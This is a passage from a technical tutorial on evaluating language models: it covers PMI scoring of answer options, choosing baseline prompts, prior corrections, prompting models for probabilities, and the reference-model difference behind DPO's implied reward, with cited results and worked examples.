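The three-term form of Bayes' rule used earlier to explain frequency bias also gives one account of what the PMI score measures. If the baseline score equals the first term, log *P*(*y*), subtracting it leaves the other two:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log P(x \mid y) - \log P(x)$$

Since log *P*(*x*) is the same for every option, the PMI score ranks answers by how probable each would make the question. In the running example, "Whirlpool bath" leads "Cup" by 6 points, so the question about submerging oneself in water would be *e*⁶, or about 403, times as probable given "Whirlpool bath" as given "Cup".

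Holtzman and colleagues argue that the corrected score is closer to what a multiple-choice test requires. The test-taker has to find the option that best explains the question, while the raw score measures how likely a writer is to produce one exact string. Their argument works well for questions about causes, where the right answer explains the question. It is less clear for yes/no questions, because "yes" and "no" make any particular question about equally probable.

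Ranking by *P*(*x* | *y*) also ignores how probable each answer was to begin with. A doctor who did this would diagnose a rare disease instead of a common one whenever the rare disease made the symptoms slightly more likely. Whether ignoring these probabilities is a mistake depends on how often each kind of answer is correct on the test.

### A correction for changed priors

A model's baseline score for a phrase reflects how often people write it. An evaluator needs to know how often that phrase is the correct option, which may be quite different. Statisticians have a standard adjustment for a classifier trained on data with one set of class frequencies and applied to data with another.

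Let *P*ₘ be the model's probabilities and *P*ₜ the probabilities on the test, where *P*ₜ(*y*) is the chance that option *y* is correct before anyone reads the question. Suppose the questions that go with a given answer are distributed in the same way in both settings, so *P*(*x* | *y*) is the same. Then Bayes' rule gives, up to a factor that is the same for every option:

$$P_m(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P_m(y) \qquad P_t(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P_t(y)$$

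Dividing one by the other removes *P*(*x* | *y*):

$$P_t(y \mid x) \propto P_m(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_t(y)}{P_m(y)}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the conditional score minus the baseline score, plus log *P*ₜ(*y*). The best score for an option is therefore its PMI score plus the log of its prior probability of being correct. If every option is equally likely to be correct beforehand, the last term is the same for all of them, and the PMI score alone gives the best ranking. No other rule can then have higher expected accuracy, because ranking by PMI always picks the option most likely to be correct.

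*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the same derivation for classifiers trained on data where a few classes are far more common than the rest. Subtracting the log of each class's training frequency produces the optimal score for a test where all classes are equally common.

The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, and that *P*(*x* | *y*) is the same in both settings. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the second assumption for rare classes, because a classifier has too few examples to learn how their inputs vary. The assumption is also doubtful for answers, because a model's training text describes people using whirlpool baths far less often than cups, and exam questions differ from ordinary text about either. The PMI score changes the ranking most when an answer is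 rare, which is also when the model has the least data for its estimates.

The correction also depends on the choice of *P*ₘ(*y*). *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses the average probability that the classifier gives to a class over all inputs. For a language model, that would be the average probability of "Cup" over all the questions on the test. The PMI score instead uses the answer's probability after one neutral prompt.

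Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, measured how much accuracy this shortcut loses. They had the instruction-tuned model FlanT5 large classify texts by comparing the probabilities of label words such as "good" and "bad". One correction, the PMI method, divided each label's probability by its probability when the input was empty. Another adjusted the labels' weights until all labels had the same average probability over the test inputs. They also used the correct labels to find the most accurate weights possible. The table gives the average accuracy over many prompts and label words for three of their six datasets: film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences that may follow from or contradict each other (SNLI) and pairs of questions that may mean the same (QQP).

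| Method | IMDB | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.4 | 45.2 | 65.4 |
| Baseline from an empty input | 92.1 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Equal averages over the test inputs | 93.1 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Best weights, found using the correct labels | 93.5 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

The empty input gives most of the possible gain, and averaging over real inputs adds 1.0 to 3.7 points across the six datasets. This supports the changed-prior account, because equalizing the labels' average probabilities should help if each label is correct about equally often. It is weaker evidence about tests like CommonsenseQA, because FlanT5 had been trained on similar tasks and the label words were the same for every input. When each question has its own options, computing the average would mean scoring each option after many unrelated questions, where most options would make no sense.

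### Why an informative prior makes the correction costly

The term log *P*ₜ(*y*) also explains why the PMI score should lose accuracy when common answers are correct more often than rare ones. In that case, the best rule uses this term to favor common answers, but the PMI score omits it.

In the running example, "Whirlpool bath" leads by 6 PMI points, so "Cup" is the better choice only if it was more than 403 times as likely to be correct beforehand. Raw scoring gives "Cup" a head start equal to the full baseline difference of 11 points, which would be the best rule only if "Cup" had been about 60,000 times as likely to be correct. The PMI score is the best rule if the two answers were equally likely. A real test is probably much closer to equal odds, even if its writers somewhat prefer common words as correct answers. If they preferred them by nine to one, the right head start for "Cup"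 would be only 2.2 points.

A small difference in unconditional scores still matters when the question provides little evidence about the answer. Suppose "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions in a yes/no test, and the PMI score favours the correct answer 70% of the time, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". Choosing by PMI score is then 70% accurate. Suppose also that the gap between the two PMI scores is always the same size, which for a calibrated model is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The best rule adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the PMI score for "yes". Because 1.39 exceeds 0.85, this rule always answers "yes" and is 80% accurate. If the model's unconditional probabilities also favour "yes" by four to one, raw scoring is the same as this rule, and subtracting the unconditional score lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

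The loss comes entirely from discarding an informative prior. If the test had equal numbers of each answer, raw scoring would still always choose "yes" and get 50% right, while PMI scoring would still get 70%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the prior is also informative on the easier part of ARC, where many correct answers are stock phrases and raw scoring did better than PMI in their tests.

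The higher accuracy in this comparison should be read with care, because a model that scores 80% by always answering "yes" has shown no ability to tell the questions apart. An evaluator should keep the prior to get the most correct answers, but remove it to find out whether the question affects the model's answer.

### Whether the score is really mutual information

The name "PMI score" is open to objection because the score compares the probabilities of two different events. In true pointwise mutual information, *P*(*y* | *x*) and *P*(*y*) concern the same event. In the score, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the answer comes right after the question, and the baseline is the probability that it comes right after some other text or at the start of a text. The ratio therefore need not be the mutual information of anything.

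A toy language with two-word texts makes the difference visible. Suppose 20% of texts begin with "it", 5% begin with "is" and 75% begin with some other word. The second word is "is" in 40% of the texts that begin with "it", in none that begin with "is" and in 10% of the rest. For the context "it" and the completion "is", the correct denominator is the overall probability that the *second* word is "is":

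$$0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.155$$

The true pointwise mutual information is log(0.40/0.155), or 0.95. An evaluator who uses an empty baseline prompt would instead divide by 0.05, the probability that a text *begins* with "is", and get log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. This score is more than twice as high because "is" is much more common as a second word than as a first word.

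True mutual information is also symmetric, so the second word raises the log-probability of the first by the same 0.95. The PMI score isn't necessarily symmetric, because swapping the context and the completion makes the model score a different text, "is it" instead of "it is". If "it" follows "is" in 30% of the texts that begin with "is", the swapped score is log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, instead of 2.08.

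Church and Hanks had already noticed a related asymmetry in their own measure. Their ratio counts one word order at a time, so it gives different values for the two orders. In 44 million words of news from 1988, for example, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. Church and Hanks kept the asymmetry because they found word order interesting, and acknowledged that the result differed from mutual information.

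The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic or the flip rule, because both hold for any two sets of scores. "Reduction in surprisal" would be a more accurate name for the score, because it measures how much less surprising the answer is after the question than after the baseline prompt (*surprisal* is a log-probability with its sign reversed). The objection does weaken the claim that the score ranks answers by how probable they make the question, which requires *P*(*y*) to be the correct average over contexts. A prompt such as "Answer:" should come closer to that average than an empty text does, because it at least puts the completion where an answer would go.

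Li and colleagues built two versions of a chatbot whose scoring formulas, by Bayes' rule, should choose the same reply in theory. One version subtracted the reply's unconditional log-probability. The other re-ranked a list of candidate replies using a separate network trained to predict the message from the reply. The version with the reverse network did better on Twitter (a BLEU score of 5.22 against 4.86) and worse on film dialogue (1.44 against 1.74). The versions also differed in how they searched for replies and which words they penalised, so the difference in scoring may explain only part of these gaps.

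### Turning the question around on COPA

Holtzman and colleagues claim that the PMI score is symmetric, and they built a test relevant to this claim from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), in which a model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. For example, after "The bar closed because", the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Their version, *COPA Flipped*, swaps cause and effect and exchanges "because" and "so". The model scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", and its answer is the context that gives "the bar closed" the higher probability.

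Both options now have the same completion, so they have the same length and the same baseline score. Dividing by length or subtracting the baseline can't change their order, so raw scores, per-token averages and PMI scores give the same accuracy on COPA Flipped, and one column is enough for all three. The first four models in the table belong to the GPT-2 family and the last four to GPT-3.

| Parameters | Original, raw score | Original, PMI score | Flipped, any score | Change in raw score |
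|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 | +2.2 |
| 350 million | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| 760 million | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | +1.0 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | +4.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 | +1.0 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 |

A symmetric PMI score would be equally accurate on the original and flipped questions. The two accuracies are within half a point of each other for two of the eight models, but three of the four GPT-3 models score more than 5 points higher on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues expected some difference because "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites, and because flipping can put a pronoun before the noun it refers to. Such awkward wording probably does lower accuracy on the flipped questions, but a score that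 changes this much with the wording isn't symmetric in practice.

They also conclude from this test that surface form competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than PMI scoring. If they are right, raw scoring should improve after flipping, which removes the competition. It improved for only four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three, including the two largest. The average gain was 0.7 points. On the original questions, switching from raw to PMI scores gained 2.9 points on average and helped seven of the eight models.

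Most of the changes from flipping are also too small to interpret. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions, and on a test of that size each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Awkward wording in the flipped questions could be hiding a real benefit from removing competition, but the experiment doesn't separately measure how much the wording lowers accuracy. For the 175-billion-parameter model, accuracy with raw scoring fell from 85.2 to 83.6 when flipping removed the competition, while subtracting the baseline on the original questions raised accuracy to 89.2. Something other than competition between synonyms, such as the general frequency of each answer, could explain that gain equally well.

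## Choosing the prompt for the baseline

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so an "unconditional" score still depends on some text, even if it is only a start-of-document marker. Qian and colleagues write the baseline in their formula as the prior probability of the answer, but that probability has no definite value until an evaluator picks a baseline prompt.

The choice of baseline prompt can change which answer wins. In the running example, the baseline scores were −8 for "Cup" and −19 for "Whirlpool bath", and the PMI scores were 1 and 7. If the evaluator switches to the baseline prompt "Product:", the baseline scores might become −9 and −13, because shops list whirlpool baths by name. The PMI scores are then −7 − (−9) = 2 and −12 − (−13) = 1, so "Cup" wins again, although the question and the conditional scores haven't changed.

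A PMI score measures the effect of the text that is in the context but not in the baseline prompt. If the baseline prompt were the whole question, every answer would get a PMI score of zero. If it kept only "what should he use? Answer:", the subtraction would still remove the evidence that the answer is something a person can use. The evaluator must therefore decide which parts of the context belong to the question and which only provide background.

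| Baseline prompt | Text for the bath question | What the baseline score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Only a start-of-text marker | How probable the answer is as the opening of a document |
| Generic cue | "Answer:" | How probable it is after that word |
| Task-specific ending | "? the answer is:" | How probable it is as the answer to some question of this kind |
| Option list without the question | The four options, then "Answer:" | How probable it is as a choice from this list |

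### An empty prompt

An empty prompt seems closest to the *P*(*y*) in the formula, but the software still has to supply at least one token because the model can only predict a token that follows another. This is usually the start-of-text marker or the marker that separates documents in the training data.

The baseline score is then the probability that a document opens with the answer. Many documents open with a headline, a name or a date. Very few open with "it was crowded.", an option in COPA, because it starts with a lowercase letter and finishes a sentence that began elsewhere. Its baseline score would be very low regardless of how often people mention crowds. An option that looks like a headline would get a higher baseline score, and subtracting that would lower its corrected score.

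Holtzman and colleagues gave up the empty prompt because they found that its estimates "vary wildly". They explain that GPT-2 and GPT-3 aren't trained to estimate the probability of an excerpt with nothing before it, and that many answers are extremely rare on public web pages. The first reason is plausible, since a 1,000-token document has one opening and 999 later positions to learn from. But they report no accuracies for the empty prompt, so we can't tell from their paper how much worse the results would have been.

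### A generic cue

The evaluation standard from Gu and colleagues, which *Dual-objective Language Models* follows, uses "Answer:" as the fixed baseline prompt. In its cloze format, the context also ends in "Answer:", so the completion comes right after "Answer:" in both runs.

This baseline averages over everything people write after "Answer:", including "B", "False" and "42". It suits short factual answers but is a poor match for completions that aren't answers. In HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, one context ending in "the pans" has the possible completion "contain egg yolks and baking soda". Gu and colleagues remove "Question:" and "Answer:" from their HellaSwag prompts to keep them close to ordinary text, and use per-character scores there instead of PMI.

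Worked examples also affect the PMI score if the baseline prompt omits them. Gu and colleagues put five solved questions before the one they score, but the baseline prompt in their formula is just "Answer:". If all five answers are short noun phrases, they make "Cup" and "Whirlpool bath" more probable and a full-sentence option less probable, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference. Keeping the examples in the baseline prompt and removing only the final question would cancel it. *Dual-objective Language Models* avoids the problem by giving no examples.

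### The domain premise

Holtzman and colleagues call their task-specific baseline prompt a *domain premise*. It is usually the ending of the context, and they wrote one for nearly every dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Domain premise |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose a cause or an effect | "because" or "so" |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | "The story continues:" |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer an everyday question | "? the answer is:" |
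| SST-2 | Label a film review positive or negative | "The quote has a tone that is" |
| TREC | Say what type of answer a question needs | "The answer to this question will be" |

In theory, both probabilities in the ratio should be conditional on the domain. The context usually makes the domain clear already, since "The bar closed because" can only be followed by a cause. The baseline prompt needs the word "because" to indicate the same domain. The baseline score of "it was 3 AM" then measures how probable it is as the cause of something, and the PMI score measures how much more probable it becomes as the cause of a bar closing.

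The domain premise helps most when the completions would be unusual after a generic cue. For example, the label "positive" fits naturally after "The quote has a tone that is", but after "Answer:" the model spreads its probability over every kind of exam answer.

A weakness of the domain premise is that someone has to write it, and no rule fixes how much of the context to keep. A short ending can also be read differently on its own. At the start of a text, "because" often opens a sentence such as "Because it was late, the bar closed", so a full stop straight after the cause is less probable than it would be in the real context. This probably lowers the baseline log-probability of every option by a similar amount, so the effect should mostly cancel when the options are compared. Some tasks have no reusable ending. In HellaSwag, for example, each context breaks off at different words, and Holtzman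 and colleagues mark no domain premise for it.

### How stable the baseline is

Evaluators can inspect a baseline prompt by ranking the answers on the baseline score alone. Holtzman and colleagues did this to check whether the models were using the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the domain premise is always "answer:", so under this ranking a given model gives the same reply to every question. That reply was right 62.2% of the time for all four GPT-2 models and two of the GPT-3 models, and 37.8% of the time for the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These figures add up to 100%, so the baseline favoured one of the two words in six models and the other word in two. The subtraction therefore pushed some models towards "yes" and others towards "no". The direction showed no regular pattern by size, since the 13-billion-parameter model, which falls between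 the two exceptions, matched the majority.

Holtzman and colleagues also tried 15 different prompt templates on SST-2. PMI scoring had the higher average accuracy for all eight models, but its accuracy varied more between templates for seven of them. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, PMI scoring averaged 66.2% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points, compared with 56.1% and 9.0 points for raw scoring. Raw scoring may have varied less partly because its accuracy was close to the 50% chance level for several models, which left less room for variation. A new template changes the context along with the baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the spread the baseline causes. Measuring that would require keeping the context fixed and changing only the baseline prompt.

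### Averaging several neutral prompts

If one prompt is unreliable, an evaluator can score each answer after several prompts and average the scores. Contextual calibration, a related method, does this with several content-free inputs. Averaging reduces the effect of any single prompt's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the prompts share, and each added prompt requires another run per answer.

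The evaluator must also choose between averaging the log-probabilities and averaging the probabilities. The choice makes a large difference when the model gives an answer very different probabilities after different prompts, as it does after "Answer:" and "Product:" in the running example.

| Baseline | "Cup" | "Whirlpool bath" | PMI scores | Lead of "Whirlpool bath" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | −8 | −19 | 1 and 7 | 6 |
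| "Product:" | −9 | −13 | 2 and 1 | −1 |
| Average of the log-probabilities | −8.5 | −16 | 1.5 and 4 | 2.5 |
| Log of the average probability | −8.4 | −13.7 | 1.4 and 1.7 | 0.3 |

Averaging probabilities matches *P*(*y*) better, because *P*(*y*) is itself an average over contexts. But an average of probabilities depends almost entirely on the prompt that makes the answer most probable. Here "Product:" makes "Whirlpool bath" about 400 times as probable as "Answer:" does, so "Answer:" has almost no influence on that answer's baseline. Averaging log-probabilities weights each prompt equally and is less sensitive to one badly chosen prompt.

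### Baselines for listed options

When the prompt lists the answer options, a model can copy them, which makes each one far more probable whatever the question is. If the baseline prompt omits the list, subtracting the baseline leaves this increase in the score, as if the question had caused it.

Suppose the question is what to drink tea from, the prompt lists "Cup" and "Whirlpool bath", and the software scores the full text of each answer. All the numbers are invented.

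| | "Cup" | "Whirlpool bath" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score with the options listed | −0.1 | −3 |
| Baseline score after "Answer:" | −8 | −19 |
| PMI score with that baseline | 7.9 | 16 |
| Baseline score after the list without the question | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| PMI score with that baseline | 0.7 | −2.3 |

The model gives "Cup" a probability of about 90%, but "Whirlpool bath" ranks first by 8 points with the "Answer:" baseline. Appearing in the list raised the score of "Whirlpool bath" by 18.3 points, and the question then lowered it by 2.3. When the baseline prompt includes the list, the corrected score measures only the effect of the question, and "Cup" ranks first.

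Huynh (2026) ran into this problem in *Consistency Without Alignment*, with a task based on a board game. The model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must help another player pick it out from 100 possible pairs. It can send only one clue from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football". Huynh scored the full text of each clue for seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

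Huynh first used a baseline prompt without the menu and later called it wrong. The probability of a clue depends on the menu it appears in, and the menus had three, four or six clues, so one set of baseline scores couldn't work for all of them. The new baseline prompt used the real menu, in the order the model had seen, with the objects taken out. The argument is sound, but Huynh doesn't report how many choices changed with the new baseline.

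Besides the PMI score, Huynh used the raw sum and the per-token average, and reports that two pairs of these rules chose the same clue 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. Huynh doesn't say which two of the three possible pairs these are, but they probably compare PMI, the main rule, with each of the others. The figures show how much the choice of scoring rule matters, but they don't measure sensitivity to the baseline prompt or show which rule is right.

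The disagreements affected the results. Huynh rated each choice from 0 to 1 by how well the clue singled out the secret pair, and choosing at random averaged 0.459 on the 125 main questions. OLMo-2-7B averaged 0.598 with raw scores and 0.601 with per-token averages, but only 0.472 with PMI scores, which is indistinguishable from random. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also beat random choice under the other two rules but not under PMI, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better under PMI. So for two of the seven models, whether they show any sign of ability depends on the scoring rule. Huynh chose PMI as the main rule before running any model, so it can't have been picked for its results.

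The same correction didn't work for letter answers. Huynh had predicted that corrected letter scores would mostly give the same choices as scoring the clues. Instead, the letter choices were unrelated to the secret pair, and in 11 of 32 combinations of model, menu and label style, the model chose the same letter every time. Subtracting a preference for "A" doesn't help if the question barely affects the letters' probabilities.

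A list of options can contain clues even without its question. If three options are fruits and one is a planet, a model may assign the planet a higher probability even without the question, and the subtraction removes that advantage even when the planet is correct. This is useful for measuring the effect of the question, but it can lower accuracy. For instruction-tuned models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend listing the options in the prompt and not normalising the probabilities.

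### Tokens, chat templates and cost

The subtraction makes sense only if the answer consists of the same tokens in both runs. Most tokenizers treat "Cup" at the start of a text and "Cup" after a space as different tokens, and a rarer word may split into a different number of pieces. An evaluator who drops the space in the baseline run therefore subtracts the score of a different token sequence. Huynh avoids this by tokenizing each option inside the full prompt. Similarly, Gu and colleagues add a space before each letter in the option list so that the "A" in the list is the same token as the "A" after "Answer:".

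Instruction-tuned models add a complication because their input normally follows a *chat template*, a fixed frame of special markers around the user's message, with another marker where the model's reply begins. An empty context has no natural equivalent in this format. If the evaluator deletes the template, the baseline measures how likely the answer is as the opening of a document. If the evaluator keeps the template but leaves the message empty, the most likely reply may be a greeting or an offer of help, so the baseline is again a poor guide to answers to questions. It is safer to keep the template and the instructions and remove only the content of the question, as in Huynh's baseline.

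Huynh also applied the chat template to two base models, which aren't tuned for it. Neither model's results were distinguishable from random choice under any of the three rules. The template may be part of the reason, so this result is weak evidence that the base models couldn't do the task.

Rounding errors matter more for a difference than for a single score, because both runs contribute errors. In Huynh's setup, 16-bit arithmetic could shift a summed log-probability by about 0.24 depending on how the software grouped the texts into batches, so a PMI lead of 0.3 could come from rounding alone. Huynh therefore scored the main questions one at a time.

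The amount of extra computation depends on the baseline prompt. With a fixed cue such as "Answer:", each distinct answer string needs only one baseline run, and the software can store the score. Gu and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA has 1,221 questions with five options each, so it needs at most 6,105 extra runs on very short texts. If the baseline prompt includes the option list, every list and every order of the options needs new runs, and four options have 24 possible orders. These prompts can also be almost as long as the originals. Stored scores are valid only for the same model, template and baseline prompt.

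### Asking the model for both probabilities

These baselines are unavailable when a provider withholds log-probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) instead asks a model to state the two probabilities and computes the PMI from its replies. In one of the paper's datasets, people saw a word and said the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% said "push", while "push" made up 0.05% of the responses to all words, so the true PMI is log(0.94/0.0005), or 7.5.

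PromptNCE uses two prompts to estimate these figures. The first shows the cue word and asks for the probability of each of a few candidate responses, plus an "OTHER" category for all other responses. The second includes a few examples from the dataset and asks how often people respond "push" across all cue words. PromptNCE then subtracts the logarithm of the second estimate from the logarithm of the first.

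Both numbers are the model's written estimates of how people behave, and PromptNCE uses them to estimate the association between two texts in a human population. It can't correct a model's own answer scores for length or frequency, because the written estimates needn't match the probability the model gives "push" after "shove".

Woodrow and Piech included an "OTHER" category because, without it, the probabilities of a handful of candidates must add up to one, even if most people would say something else. On word associations, adding the category raised the rank correlation between the model's conditional estimates and the human frequencies from 0.21 to 0.45. On ChaosNLI, where people chose among three labels for how two sentences relate, the candidates already covered every label, and the correlation was 0.80 with or without it.

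The theory behind the method supports it less well. Woodrow and Piech start from a result about picking the true response out of a set of random distractors. An ideal solver's probability for each candidate is proportional to *P*(*y* | *x*)/*P*(*y*), which already includes the division by the base rate. Dividing by the base rate again would correct for it twice. PromptNCE avoids this because its prompt has the model estimate how likely people are to give each response, which is a different task. That task is reasonable, but the result about distractors no longer guarantees the estimate, so the support for PromptNCE comes from its experiments.

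Those experiments show that the baseline is the hard part. The table gives rank correlations with the true PMI for Claude Sonnet 4. GoEmotions, the third dataset, consists of online comments that people labelled with emotions.

| Ranking based on | Word associations | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptNCE | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE with the true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | About the same |
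| True base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

On word associations, the rarity of each response, without the cue word, can rank the pairs better than PromptNCE does. On GoEmotions, the true base rates do better alone than when combined with the model's conditional estimates. High correlations on these two datasets are therefore poor evidence that the model has captured how the two texts are related. ChaosNLI is better evidence, because base rates are useless there and the correlation still reaches 0.78.

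Describing the setting improved the base-rate estimates, as a domain premise is meant to do. On word associations, the more detailed prompt raised the estimates' rank correlation with the true base rates from 0.63 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.63 to 0.81 for GPT-5.2. Some of this gain may come from the typical values that the prompt also gives for common and rare words.

Averaging a model's repeated estimates doesn't help much. Woodrow and Piech had GPT-5.2 estimate the conditional probabilities of 50 word pairs ten times, using a simpler prompt without a candidate list. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only 0.43 with the human data. Averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to 0.44.

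## Using a second model as the baseline

A PMI score compares the probabilities one model assigns to the same answer after two different texts. An evaluator can also keep the text the same and compare two models. Developers usually make a chatbot by training a base model further, first on example replies and then often on people's choices between pairs of replies. If the chatbot assigns a reply a higher probability than the base model does, the extra training raised that probability. The two methods are easy to confuse because both subtract one log-probability from another. An evaluator who changes the text and the model at once gets a score that mixes the effects of both changes.

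### What each difference measures

Call the tested model *T* and the second one, the *reference model*, *R*. Each has a conditional score, *s*, and a baseline score, *b*.

| Difference | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context effect (the PMI score) | $s_T(y \mid x) - b_T(y)$ | How much did the question raise this reply in the tested model? |
| Training effect | $s_T(y \mid x) - s_R(y \mid x)$ | How much did training raise this reply after this question? |
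| Mixed difference | $s_T(y \mid x) - b_R(y)$ | How much did the question and the training raise it together? |

The last two rows assume that *R* is the model from which the training of *T* started. The mixed difference is the training effect plus the reference model's own context effect:

$$s_T(y \mid x) - b_R(y) = \big[s_T(y \mid x) - s_R(y \mid x)\big] + \big[s_R(y \mid x) - b_R(y)\big]$$

A high value can come from either bracketed term. An evaluator could compute a mixed difference by accident, for example by reusing baseline scores from an older version of the model.

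Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Should I lend my brother money?" and the evaluator scores two replies. All the numbers are invented.

| | "It depends." | "It's important to set clear boundaries." |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, with the question | −10 | −15 |
| Starting model, with the question | −10 | −20 |
| Tuned model, neutral prompt | −14 | −17 |
| Starting model, neutral prompt | −12 | −22 |
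| Context effect in the tuned model | 4 | 2 |
| Training effect | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed difference | 2 | 7 |

The tuned model's raw scores put "It depends." 5 points ahead of the remark about boundaries, which means the model is 148 times as likely to write "It depends." Subtracting the starting model's scores reverses the ranking, because training made the remark 148 times as probable and left the probability of "It depends." unchanged. Both rankings are correct, but the second measures the effect of training and doesn't predict what the chatbot will write.

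The training effect can help show what a model learned in training. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts a base model's logits from a fine-tuned model's in the same contexts and collects the tokens whose logits rose most. Logits are the scores a model gives tokens before converting those scores to probabilities. Within one context, differences in logits rank tokens in the same order as differences in log-probability.

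Log-ratios add up across training stages, so the difference between two models' log-probabilities covers all the training between them. If the baseline is the base model, the difference includes both the training on example replies and the later training on human preferences. Using the model saved between those two stages as the baseline leaves only the effect of the preference training.

### The implied reward

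The training effect has a second meaning for models trained on people's choices. In the older method, developers first train a *reward model*, which gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*). They then train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, the aim is to find the distribution *P* that maximises

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_R(y \mid x)}\right]$$

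where β sets the strength of the penalty. To solve this, define a new distribution that multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_R(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum over all possible replies that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *P*\*. The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the best model is *P*\*.

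If training has reached this optimum, *P*\* is the tuned model, and taking logarithms gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[s_T(y \mid x) - s_R(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term in brackets is the training effect. The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so ranking those replies by training effect also ranks them by reward. This doesn't work for replies to different prompts, because *Z*(*x*) changes with the prompt and takes a lot of computation to estimate.

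Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to do without a separate reward model. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks one reply over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The unknown term cancels in that difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore adjusts the chatbot until its training effects predict the choices in the data. The scaled log-ratio, β times the training effect, is the chatbot's *implied reward*.

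The value of β affects the strength of the predicted preference but not the ranking. In the example, the remark about boundaries leads by 5 points. With β = 0.1, that is a reward difference of 0.5, and the formula predicts that 62% of people would choose the remark. With β = 1, the reward difference is 5, and the predicted share is 99%.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out where perfect training would leave the raw scores. If a share α of people prefer reply *w* to reply *l*, then

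$$s_T(w \mid x) - s_T(l \mid x) = \big[s_R(w \mid x) - s_R(l \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The remark about boundaries trailed "It depends." by 10 points in the starting model. If 62% of people prefer the remark and β = 0.1, perfect training adds 5 points and leaves it 5 behind, as in the example. It would overtake "It depends." only if more than 73% preferred it. So a model's raw ranking can contradict the majority even after perfect training.

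The implied reward also has limits that more training can't remove. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study preferences that no single score per reply can represent. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 88% to prefer A to C. The real figure may be 75%, or most people may even prefer C to A, and even a larger model trained with DPO can't match all three figures. Wills and colleagues also warn that a reply can have the higher log-ratio even though training made it less probable. If one reply's log-probability fell by 1 in training and the other's by 4, the first ranks higher although the chatbot has become less likely to write either.

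Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that the algebra works for any two models under mild conditions. For example, one can treat Llama as a reward-tuned version of Gemma, even though Meta and Google developed them separately. The formula always returns a reward value, so getting one is not evidence that training followed that reward.

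### Tests with and without the reference

Testing whether the reference helps requires pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better reply scores higher, and guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench* (2024) tested 14 DPO-trained models on such pairs, with and without subtracting the reference. Every model was less accurate without the reference, by 4.5 to 18.0 points and about 12 on average. Length bias alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because raw scores favour short replies and the benchmark's better replies are of similar length or shorter.

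Removing the reference caused some of the largest drops on safety questions, up to 48.7 points. On reasoning questions, 11 of the 14 models did better without it, usually by a few points. Many of these questions compare two pieces of code that differ by only a token or two, so there is little bias from wording to subtract.

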